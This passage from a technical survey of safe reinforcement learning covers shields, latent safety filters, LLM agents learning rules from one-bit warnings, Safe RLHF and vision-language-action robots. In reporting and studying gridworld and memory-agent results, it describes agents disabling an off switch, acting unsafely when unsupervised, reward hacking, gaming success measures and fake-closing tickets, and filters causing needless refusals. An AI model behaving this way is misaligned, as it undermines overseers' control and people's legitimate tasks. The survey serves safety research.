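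The robot infers these quantities from its own movements. Before training, a neural network learns a set of basis functions $g_1, \dots, g_k$, and the predicted next state is a weighted sum of them:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

The robot fits the weights $b_i$ to its recent movements by least squares, which takes little computation. The same push produces a different movement on a slippery floor, so the weights change. Both the policy and the shield receive the updated weights.

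If the robot is far from every hazard, the policy acts freely. Otherwise, the shield works through four steps.

1. It samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead.
2. It computes the predicted clearance from the nearest hazard.
3. It subtracts twice the current bound on the prediction error, to allow for errors in the positions of both the robot and the hazard.
4. It picks at random among the actions with the largest positive results. If none is positive, it takes the action with the highest result.

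If an action's predicted clearance is 0.10 metres and the error bound is 0.03 metres, the shield allows it with 0.04 metres to spare. If the predictions get worse and the bound rises to 0.06 metres, the shield blocks the same action. The shield sets this bound using an adaptive form of conformal calibration, the method used to set the stopping threshold in the rice experiment.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$. Here $\delta$ is the share of steps where the prediction error exceeds its bound, and $\bar\epsilon$ covers the steps where the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem does not give the size of $\bar\epsilon$, so it alone cannot certify a robot for which the shield often finds no safe action.

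The tests used eight combinations of robot and task from Safety-Gymnasium, with three seeds each. The hidden quantities lay outside their training range, and there were more obstacles than in training. Combined with a training term that discourages costly actions, the shield balanced reward and violations consistently well. The six earlier methods did worse on this balance, even though they received the true hidden quantities as inputs. Some had few violations but also little reward. The full method took 5% to 45% longer per episode than the policy it was built on.

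This robot observes its full state except for the hidden quantities, and its designer has specified how to compute a violation from the positions. Neither is true of the delivery robot. A measurement behind a wall does not change how the robot moves, so it would not change the weights $b_i$.

### A shield with a learned backup policy

Whether an action is too dangerous depends on what the robot does next. Driving fast towards a corner may be harmless if the robot brakes at once but disastrous if it keeps going. *Recovery RL*, an earlier method, estimates risk by assuming that the robot returns to its usual behaviour after the action. It can therefore block actions that would have been safe if the robot had taken corrective action in time.

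*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a separate backup policy only to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. The shield permits an action if the risk would be low enough with the backup policy taking over immediately afterwards. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. Training assigns rejected actions a value of zero, which teaches the task policy to stop proposing them.

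Each step has its own risk limit $\epsilon_t$, and the limits add up to at most the total risk $\epsilon$ that the designer allows. If a total of 5% is spread evenly over 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%. The method also covers rules about sequences of events, such as a rule in the video game Seaquest that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A small automaton tracks progress through the rule, and its state becomes part of the agent's state.

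What the shield can guarantee depends on what it knows.

- If it knows all the transition probabilities, it keeps the risk within the limit from the first episode.
- If it estimates them from data, the guarantee begins only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- If it estimates the risk directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training.

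In the second case, the required number of visits to each pair of state and action grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger shows itself, $\epsilon'$ is the tolerated error in the risk, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a grid of 49 states and four actions, with $H = 20$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 1.6 billion visits per pair, ignoring a constant factor. The dangerous pairs need as many visits as the safe ones. A robot that learns in the real world would do an enormous amount of damage before the theorem applied to it.

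In practice the method needed far less data. In the small test environments, both learning versions kept the risk within the limit in almost all cases by the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version that is given the probabilities with ProbShield, which is given them too. Their method earned more reward in all four environments. In one of them, the required safety probability was 96%. Their method reached 95.1%, which is within measurement error of the requirement, and ProbShield reached 99.0%. Part of the gain in reward there evidently came from using more of the permitted risk.

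The guarantees assume that the agent observes its state and receives correct labels. A version for camera images replaces the state with the latent state of a world model, and its guarantees hold only if that model is accurate. In Seaquest, this version earned more reward than similar methods and had few violations.

A risk limit also gives the delivery robot more freedom than a shield based on belief supports. With a 5% limit on each decision, a robot with a microphone could take the shortcut when it hears nothing, as it could with a safety critic.

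### Recognising failure before it is visible

Some failures, such as spilling sweets from a bag while lifting it, are easy to recognise but very hard to describe in terms of positions and speeds. Nakamura and colleagues handle such cases with a latent safety filter, which learns what counts as failure from labelled images and uses a world model to work out when failure has become unavoidable.

Their starting point is a recursion from control theory. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$. Then

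$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from state $s$ onward if it does its best to avoid failure. Suppose the current margin is 0.5 and the available actions lead to states with values of −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. The best action leads to 0.2, so $V(s) = 0.2$ and the robot can still avoid failure. If the best action led only to −0.1, $V(s)$ would be −0.1 and failure would be certain, even though the current margin is 0.5 and nothing has spilled yet.

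Because neither $\ell$ nor $f$ is available as a formula for the sweets, a classifier trained on labelled images supplies $\ell$, and the world model's prediction of the next latent state replaces $f$. The robot learns the value and a fallback policy entirely inside this model, so it needs no real failures beyond those in the recordings. The filter allows an action if the value of the predicted next state is above a threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over, as in the wax experiment.

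To make the recursion easier to learn, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

This version has only one solution, so it avoids the useless one that marks everything unsafe. As with a safety critic, discounting makes distant failures look less serious. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure $k$ steps away and −1 from then on, the value is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is already positive seven steps before the failure. A threshold above zero partly compensates for this. With a threshold of 0.3, one of those used on the robots, the filter would react nine steps before the failure.

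### Latent safety filters on simulated and real robots

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The fallback policy, which used camera images and the car's heading, avoided a crash from 240 of the 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable. A policy that learned from the true state succeeded from 246.

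They then removed all right turns from the world model's training data. The new filter rated a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could have saved the car. This gap made the filter too cautious, but a gap can also make a filter too permissive, because a world model cannot predict a failure that is missing from its training data. The data must therefore include recordings of failures.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over, though it was allowed to touch and tilt them. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier reported a violation at step 28, when they had fallen.

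| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a red block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row of figures comes from 50 trials. SQRL, applied here in the same world model, blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. Halving that limit prevented only three more accidents but left the arm's task unfinished in most trials. The latent safety filter still failed in one in five trials.

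For the real robot, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories with an open bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They also trained a deliberately careless policy on demonstrations in which the bag was lifted by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed, so the policy had never encountered a spill. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, losing only one sweet in three of those. The filter did not hinder a careful policy, which lost one Skittle over 15 runs with or without it.

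The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The image encoder probably recognised them as similar bags, but the world model had never learned how they move. Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, because the learned world model, classifier and value function may contain errors.

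Such a filter enforces one fixed rule. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the rule during operation by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. The filter treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold. This is a convenient way to specify what counts as harm, but it does not help if the harm is not visible in the robot's images. For example, a photograph of a busy laboratory would be useless to a delivery robot that only sees the laboratory's outside wall.

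### How a latent state forces needless refusals

If the same latent state represents both safe and dangerous situations, a filter that catches nearly all the dangerous ones must also reject many safe ones. Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe ones are rejected in a task where a ball rolls through a maze with a randomly placed block.

Mootz and colleagues divide the latent states into 100 groups of similar states and the actions into nine groups, which makes 900 cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must refuse every recorded hazard has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, along with all the safe actions in it. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in such cells, and they prove that no filter of this kind can refuse fewer safe actions.

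The reasoning is as strict as a belief-support shield's. If the delivery robot's cells are "shortcut after a hum" and "shortcut in silence", both contain some spoiled measurements, so the overlap for the shortcut is 100%.

In the maze, the overlap was 96 to 97% for the unchanged world model, 94 to 96% when the safety labels entered its training, and 44 to 46% for a separate encoder trained only on the labels. These figures depend on how finely the latent states are grouped. With 200 groups instead of 100, the overlap was about 85% for the unchanged model and 37% for the separate encoder. The overlap is therefore more useful for ranking latent states than for predicting how many actions a real filter will refuse.

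The filters in the tests used a classifier that could also distinguish situations within a cell, so they refused far fewer safe actions than one would expect from the overlap. The filter with the separate encoder still had an advantage, refusing about half as many safe actions as the other two at the same calibrated miss rate.

The 600 pairs of scenes show where the difference comes from. The two scenes in a pair differ only in the block's position, which makes the same action safe in one and harmful in the other. In the unchanged world model, the typical distance between a pair's two latent states was about 0.001% of the distance between unrelated scenes. Training with the labels raised this to 1%, and the separate encoder reached 88%. The filter on the unchanged model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It blocked the action in both scenes of 484 pairs, causing 484 needless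 refusals, and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116, missing 116 hazards. Changing the filter's threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other.

### The price of missing fewer hazards

The table shows how many additional safe actions a filter refuses for each additional hazard it catches, calculated from the refusal rates that Mootz and colleagues report at different calibration levels. About 17% of the recorded actions were hazards, and the calculation assumes that the filter's miss rate equals the permitted rate.

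| Permitted miss rate lowered | Unchanged world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | 3 | 1 |
| From 10% to 5% | 9 | 4 |
| From 5% to 2% | 18 | 8 |
| From 2% to 1% | 50 | 22 |
| From 1% to 0.5% | 152 | 42 |
| From 0.5% to 0.2% | 187 | 54 |

Each further reduction in the miss rate adds more needless stops than the last. A designer who considers a collision as bad as 30 needless stops should set the first filter to a miss rate of 2% and the second to 1%. A better latent state can thus improve safety as well as performance, because a stricter setting then causes fewer needless stops.

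Counting blocked plans individually probably understates their effect, because after the ball brakes, the planner may produce nearly the same plan, which the filter then blocks again. With the unchanged world model, the ball got stuck in 61% of the episodes where it could have reached its goal, compared with 22% for the separate encoder. The filter using the unchanged world model also had fewer wall contacts, 1% against 6%, but a ball that hardly moves has few chances to hit a wall.

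As in the rice experiment, stopping has to be safe. The guarantee requires braking to prevent a collision whenever one is still avoidable. Mootz and colleagues found that in 2,500 simulated stops, the ball always came to rest without a later contact.

The calibration used hazards from random actions, but in operation a planner proposes them. The planner searches for the plan that looks best, and its hazards may be harder to recognise than random ones. The 2% limit therefore does not formally cover the planner's proposals, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to future work.

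## Language-model agents that write safety rules from one-bit warnings

Shields and safety filters need a model of the environment or a record of past violations before they can block anything. A language model already has general knowledge about boxes, databases and code reviews, so it might identify a hazard from a few warnings. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested this idea with a method called EPO-Safe. The model's weights never change, and the agent records everything it learns in a short list of plain-English rules.

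### How EPO-Safe turns warnings into rules

In the side-effects gridworld, where a box blocks the way to the goal, the prompt contains the map, the effect of each move and the visible reward, but not the hidden penalty for pushing the box into a corner. The agent starts with a single instruction, to navigate to the target efficiently, and then runs the following loop three times.

1. The model reads the map and the current rules and writes out a complete plan of moves. It does this three times, in separate calls that share no memory.
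2. The environment carries out each plan and records the visible reward and a warning for every step that broke the hidden safety rule.
3. The model receives the three plans with their rewards and warnings. The prompt asks which actions came before the warnings, what the episodes without warnings did differently, and what the rules should now be. The new list can have at most ten rules.
4. The new list replaces the old one, and the agent discards everything else from the round.

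The shortest route starts with a step down, which pushes the box into a corner. In one run, two of the first three plans did this and drew a warning, while the other happened to push the box sideways. The agent then wrote, "X cells are directionally hazardous: entering from the north is dangerous", where X marks the box. After that, every plan took the safe route, which is two steps longer.

Gallego regards such rules as correct reasoning about the hazard. This one is correct for this map, but the danger comes from the corner, not the direction of the push. Because every episode uses the same map, the agent cannot tell from the warnings which of the two is responsible. On a map with a corner to the east, the same rule could cause the damage it is meant to prevent. Another learned list, for a different gridworld, just gives a sequence of eight moves that worked.

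### The test environments

Gallego used two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three random seeds per environment. Five environments come from the AI Safety Gridworlds. Three of these are side effects, absent supervisor and the boat race. The fourth has an off switch that the agent can disable, and the fifth has an item called whisky, which gives 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. The table shows what a safe and an unsafe plan earn in each environment.

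| Gridworld | Safe plan: visible / hidden score | Unsafe plan: visible / hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 43 / 43 | 45 / 35 |
| Absent supervisor, nobody watching | 41 / 41 | 47 / 17 |
| Off switch | 42 / 42 | 38 / 38 |
| Boat race | 10 / 20 | −5 / −10 |
| Whisky and gold | 44 / 44 | about 1 / −4 |

By these scores, visible reward conflicts with safety only in the side effects and absent supervisor tasks. The two also conflict in the off switch task if every episode is counted. In that task, a tile freezes the agent in half of the episodes unless it first presses a button that disables the tile. The scores in the table leave out the frozen episodes, which earn nothing. With them included, an agent that leaves the button alone averages 21 points, while one that presses it gets 38.

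The five text scenarios recreate the same problems in office work, with five episodes per round instead of three. In the database scenario, the agent can replace a schema in one step for 48 visible points, but this destroys data and the hidden score is 37. A gradual migration earns 46 on both scores. In the ticket scenario, closing ten support tickets without solving them earns 30 visible points and a hidden score of −10, while solving them earns 10 on both.

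### How often the agent learned to be safe

One comparison agent keeps its first prompt throughout. Another goes through the same loop as EPO-Safe but never receives a warning. The table gives the median hidden score in the last round, with the range over three seeds.

| Gridworld and model | EPO-Safe | Reflection on reward alone | Fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, Claude | 43 (35 to 43) | 35 (35 to 38) | 38 (35 to 38) |
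| Side effects, Gemini | 43 (all seeds) | 35 (all seeds) | 35 (all seeds) |
| Absent supervisor, Claude | 25 (17 to 41) | 17 (all seeds) | 17 (all seeds) |
| Absent supervisor, Gemini | 41 (all seeds) | 41 (17 to 41) | 17 (all seeds) |
| Boat race, Claude | 20 (all seeds) | −10 (−11 to 20) | 20 (all seeds) |
| Boat race, Gemini | 20 (2.7 to 20) | 12 (−16 to 20) | 20 (all seeds) |

EPO-Safe also finished all 30 runs in the text scenarios without a warning. The ticket scenario gives the most convincing result, because the agent gave up two thirds of its visible reward in every run. In side effects, the agent ended up safe in five of six runs.

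EPO-Safe did less well in the Absent Supervisor environment than Gallego's discussion suggests. Gallego's text gives a hidden score of 41 for both models, but the median for Claude is 25. Because there were only three seeds, each run's results can be worked out from the published medians and ranges. One Claude run avoided the forbidden tile in all three final episodes, another crossed it in two, both with the supervisor present, and the third crossed it in all three. EPO-Safe therefore fully succeeded in one of three runs with Claude and in all three with Gemini.

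The run with two crossings had no warnings in its final round. Warnings cover only penalties missing from the visible reward, which already includes the penalty when the supervisor is present. A fixed-prompt run crossed the tile in all three final episodes without a warning. An absence of warnings is therefore not enough to show that an agent is safe here. According to one learned rule, the tile triggers warnings "regardless of other conditions". This is false, but following the rule leads to safe behaviour.

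### One warning for a whole episode

Gallego also tested warnings that do not identify the step and reports that the final results matched those from step-level warnings in all environments, but the published comparison covers only side effects, the off switch and the boat race. The agent learned just as fast in side effects and needed one more round at the off switch. In the boat race, it began with the safe policy, switched to the worst one in the second round, and recovered in the third.

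These episode-level warnings also carried more than one bit because, according to the prompts in Gallego's workshop paper, the agent received the number of warnings in each episode. This makes no difference in the side effects environment, where an unsafe plan triggers a single warning. In the boat race, however, the bad policy triggered 15 warnings in 20 steps, which is much stronger evidence against the whole plan than a single bit would be.

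### False warnings on safe steps

To simulate an unreliable monitor, Gallego added false warnings to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of safe steps. The agent used Claude, and its prompt mentioned that warnings might occasionally be noisy. At the 50% rate, the average hidden score was 15% lower than with a perfect monitor. The largest drop was 59%, in the absent supervisor environment.

The average understates how much the agent failed to learn, because all of the loss from 50% false warnings came from two environments. The score fell from 43 to 35 in side effects and from 41 to 17 in absent supervisor, while the false warnings did no harm in the off switch, boat race and whisky environments. The two lower scores are exactly those of an agent that takes the unsafe route in every episode. Gallego describes the result in side effects as a partially safe policy, but any mixture of safe and unsafe episodes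 would have scored above 35. The agent therefore kept none of the benefit of the warnings in the two environments where the published scores show a conflict between reward and safety. It had already lost the benefit at 10% false warnings in side effects and at 20% in absent supervisor.

The baseline of 41 for absent supervisor is also generous, because it matches the best of the three clean runs with Claude. The worst scored 17 without any false warnings, so some of the 59% may be ordinary variation between runs.

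In the boat race, the agent did worst with only 5% false warnings, when its score fell from 20 to −10. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings mislead the agent, while many prompt it to look for patterns. The drop could also be due to chance, since the agent had switched to the same policy for a round when episode-level warnings were accurate.

At higher noise levels, one learned rule counted an action as dangerous only if it drew warnings at the same position in at least two episodes. This filters out random false alarms, but it would also filter out harm that occurs only some of the time. The delivery robot's shortcut has a 10% chance of spoiling a measurement on each trip. If the robot takes it three times in a round, the chance of at least two spoiled measurements is only 2.8%, so under this rule it would nearly always dismiss the risk as noise.

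Gallego did not test missed warnings, and expects them to be worse than false ones because they leave blind spots.

### Does reflecting on reward alone make agents less safe?

Gallego concludes that reflection on reward alone "actively degrades safety" because agents use it to justify reward hacking. The evidence comes mainly from the boat race. Claude sailed the right way round in every run with the fixed prompt, but ended up with the worst policy in two of three runs when it reflected on reward alone.

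This is an odd example of reward hacking because the bad policy also earns less visible reward, −5 instead of 10. An agent exploiting the reward would have stayed with the safe policy. The reflection seems to have made the agent both worse at its task and less safe.

The wording of the prompt probably contributes. The comparison agent got the same questions about safety warnings as EPO-Safe, and Gallego's prompt included "No safety warnings" after every episode, even those with violations. The agent therefore had a violation signal that was always 0, so it was not an observation-only learner. A fair comparison would leave out both the questions about warnings and the false answers.

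The other environments offer little support for the conclusion. In the side effects environment with Claude, the comparison agent took the unsafe route in eight of nine final episodes, and the agent with the fixed prompt took it in seven. In the absent supervisor environment with Gemini, reflecting on reward raised the median hidden score from 17 to 41, presumably because the agent learned from the penalties it received under supervision. In the text scenarios, the agent that reflected on reward never had a higher median number of warnings than the agent with the fixed prompt. In the ticket scenario with Claude, its median was 16, compared with 50 for the fixed prompt.

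Better evidence comes from studies that train the model itself. Çağatan and Zhao optimised language models directly for visible reward in the same family of gridworlds. That reward rose reliably, but hidden safety did not improve and sometimes got worse. They attribute this to a lack of exploration, saying that the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and settled on it before trying the safe one.

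Prior safety training can change the outcome. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools where a language model scores safety and helpfulness separately. After safety training, further training on helpfulness alone preserved 84% of the safety gains. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an agent that does not learn a hidden objective by optimising another may still retain what it has already learned about safety.

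### How much the model knew beforehand

EPO-Safe found safe plans within one or two rounds, and a whole gridworld run lasts only nine episodes. The reinforcement-learning agents in the original gridworld study trained for a million steps, but those agents had to discover how movement works and where the goal is, while EPO-Safe's prompt describes both. Gallego found that this description was essential, since agents given a minimal prompt could not generate alternative routes and the warnings did not help them.

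The models also start with relevant knowledge. The prompt for side effects calls the game Sokoban, a well-known puzzle in which a box in a corner is stuck for good. The gridworlds have been public since 2017, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. Gallego replies that the agents without warnings failed, so prior knowledge alone is not enough. This supports the claim that the warnings matter, but it does not show that the agents inferred the hazard from the warnings alone. A single warning may have been enough to trigger an explanation that the model had already learned.

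*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) examines this question for language models that write models of a partially observed environment. It compares a language model's single proposal with a full method that refines it using data. Refinement raised the share of episodes won from 30% to 100% in one environment and from 14% to 83% in another, but only from 49% to 60% in a third. The paper cautions that even where the final world model was right, the language model may have favoured that answer from the start.

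A stricter test of EPO-Safe would reverse a hazard, so that the agent gets a warning for pushing the box sideways but not for pushing it into the corner. Prior knowledge of Sokoban would then suggest the wrong rule. If the agent still learned the right one within nine episodes, it would have learned it from the warnings. I suspect it would learn this simple reversal, because each warning identifies the exact step, but would struggle if each warning covered a whole episode.

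### A hidden objective in a visible world

In these gridworlds, the prompt gives the agent the map, but the agent does not know what counts as harm. EPO-Safe therefore addresses the problem of an observation-only learner rather than a sensor-limited agent.

Suppose the delivery robot without a microphone used EPO-Safe. If it took the shortcut in all nine runs, there would be a 39% chance that it spoiled no measurement and so concluded that the shortcut is safe. If it received a warning, it would probably write a rule against the shortcut and earn 6 points from then on. It could not write a rule that singles out the dangerous runs, because it has no microphone to detect them.

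With a microphone, a useful rule is to take the shortcut only in silence. The model could probably guess this rule from a single warning after a hum. Checking the guess would be harder, because on average only two or three of nine runs include a hum. The agent also discards its episodes after each round, so it could estimate a 10% or 31% risk only by keeping running counts in its rules.

EPO-Safe also plans the whole episode at once, so it can use only observations available before the first move. If the hum started halfway down the corridor, the agent could not react to it. A version that chose one action at a time could, but Gallego did not test one. EPO-Safe's formal objective is zero expected warnings, so an agent that followed it strictly would give up the shortcut even with the microphone.

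### Keeping safety knowledge in written rules

Written rules are easier to check and correct than the latent states and critics of earlier methods, since a person can read them before the agent acts and fix a mistake by editing a sentence. They also work with models whose weights are not accessible. But they cover only harms the agent has already encountered, and they help only if the model follows them. Gallego compared EPO-Safe with versions that lack some component, but not with another method for improving prompts or an ordinary safe learning algorithm, so its efficiency relative to those alternatives is unknown.

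Other systems keep more of the evidence behind each rule. *SHE* (2026) stores each rule in its own record, with the condition that triggers it, the harmful pattern, harmless exceptions and the identifiers of the episodes that support it. A separate memory pairs blocked cases with allowed ones. The episode identifiers would help with the overly broad rule about pushing from the north, because a reviewer could see that all its evidence comes from one map.

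*AutoSpec* (2026) starts with rules written by experts, such as a ban on commands that delete a whole disk, and refines them using labelled records of agents' actions. Whenever a record contradicts the rules, the system looks for a revision that fits the record. The rules are symbolic, so a program can check an action against them without needing a language model to interpret the wording.

Accumulated experience can also make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents that store strategies and past results as memory. Some became less likely to refuse harmful requests, and others began to exploit the measure of success during deployment. In one experiment, safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. A three-round test like Gallego's could not detect a collapse that late.

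### Separate reward and cost in language-model training

When developers can change the model's weights, they can train it directly on a separate violation signal. The standard method for chat models is Safe RLHF, which extends reinforcement learning from human feedback. It uses human preference labels for helpfulness to train a reward model, and separate labels for harmfulness to train a cost model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, 2025). The language model then trains to maximise reward while a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit on expected cost (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025). The violation signal here is a learned estimate, so it misses the kinds of harm that the human labellers missed.

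According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a successor, HC-RLHF, replaces this limit on an average with a high-confidence guarantee. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji et al. (2025) extended the approach to models that also process images and reported that safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

Agents that use tools need feedback on their actions as well as their answers. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives each complete episode separate scores for tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. Training on these scores improved safety over standard methods while keeping the agents competitive at their tasks.

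### SafeVLA

The most detailed results come from robotics. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in words into a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model in simulated homes to find, pick up and fetch objects.

The binary violation signal covers five kinds of events: getting stuck in corners, knocking over fragile items, dislodging precariously balanced objects, touching dangerous equipment, and hitting obstacles the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. Avoiding the last kind requires memory, and the policy receives a window of past observations and actions. If a violation lasts several steps, only the final step is labeled 1, and Zhang and colleagues leave better credit assignment to future work.

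The budget was 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of model on reward alone, and was enforced with Lagrange multipliers. Another comparison method subtracts a fixed penalty from FLaRe's reward.

| Task | SafeVLA: success | Cost | FLaRe: success | Cost | FLaRe with fixed penalty: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% | 1.9 | 82.2% | 12.4 | 75.0% | 4.8 |
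| Pick it up | 92.8% | 0.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 91.8% | 7.5 |
| Find and fetch it | 63.7% | 8.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 | 45.0% | 18.2 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA reduced total cost by 84% relative to FLaRe and had slightly higher success rates. The fixed penalty, applied to the same violations, was much less effective. It lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points in the fetching task and did not reduce the cost of picking objects up.

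The robot also needs enough opportunities to break the rules during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple single rooms without the hazardous features, its cost when searching for objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

When finding objects, the robot had stayed within its budget of about 2.3 violations per episode. It exceeded that budget when its surroundings had new colours, lighting or materials, averaging between 2.5 and 3.2 violations. This is still far fewer than FLaRe committed under normal conditions.

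### ShieldVLA

SafeVLA gets its costs from a simulator that can check every step. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) needs only one bit per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened, and combines it with the general knowledge of a vision-language model.

1. The vision-language model rates every camera frame on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it.
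2. A weighted sum of the answers gives each frame a danger score $\rho$.
3. A logistic regression compares these scores with the episode labels and turns them into a safety margin, $\hat\ell = -(a\rho + b)$, which is positive for safe frames. The labels determine only the two numbers $a$ and $b$.
4. A safety critic learns from these margins whether the robot can still avoid a violation, using nearly the same recursion as the latent safety filter.
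5. Where the critic considers the policy's action safe, training increases only the reward. Elsewhere, it increases only the estimated safety.

The method uses the vision-language model only during training, and the deployed robot has no separate shield. Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks, with 200 test episodes each. They count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation, so the figures are lower than in the previous table.

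| Task | SafeVLA: success | Cost | ShieldVLA: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 22% | 2.7 | 32% | 1.3 |
| Indoor navigation | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.9 |
| Find an object at home | 59% | 1.8 | 68% | 1.4 |
| Find and fetch it | 34% | 9.0 | 49% | 5.5 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.5 |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in every task. It reduced cost by an average of 47% over the five rows, less than the 57% in the paper's summary. The robots still broke a rule or failed to reach the goal in a third to two thirds of episodes, so none is close to reliable.

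To find out what the ratings add, Tayal and Nambi replaced them with a collision signal for each step and kept the rest of the method.

| Task | Collision signal: success | Cost | Ratings: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor navigation | 31% | 2.8 | 54% | 6.9 |
| Find an object at home | 65% | 1.6 | 68% | 1.4 |
| Find and fetch it | 60% | 7.1 | 49% | 5.5 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 25% | 1.2 | 45% | 3.5 |

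They conclude that the binary signal makes the robot too cautious because it doesn't indicate how close a collision is. This fits the results for indoor navigation and the robot arm, where the binary signal led to far fewer successes but also less than half the cost. But in the fetching task, the robot succeeded more often with the binary signal and had a higher cost. A designer who cares mainly about avoiding collisions might well prefer the binary signal for the arm.

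Like EPO-Safe, ShieldVLA gets most of its detailed knowledge of hazards from a pretrained model and uses the violation labels only to adjust it. A few labels are therefore enough for hazards that are visible on camera and that people have often described.
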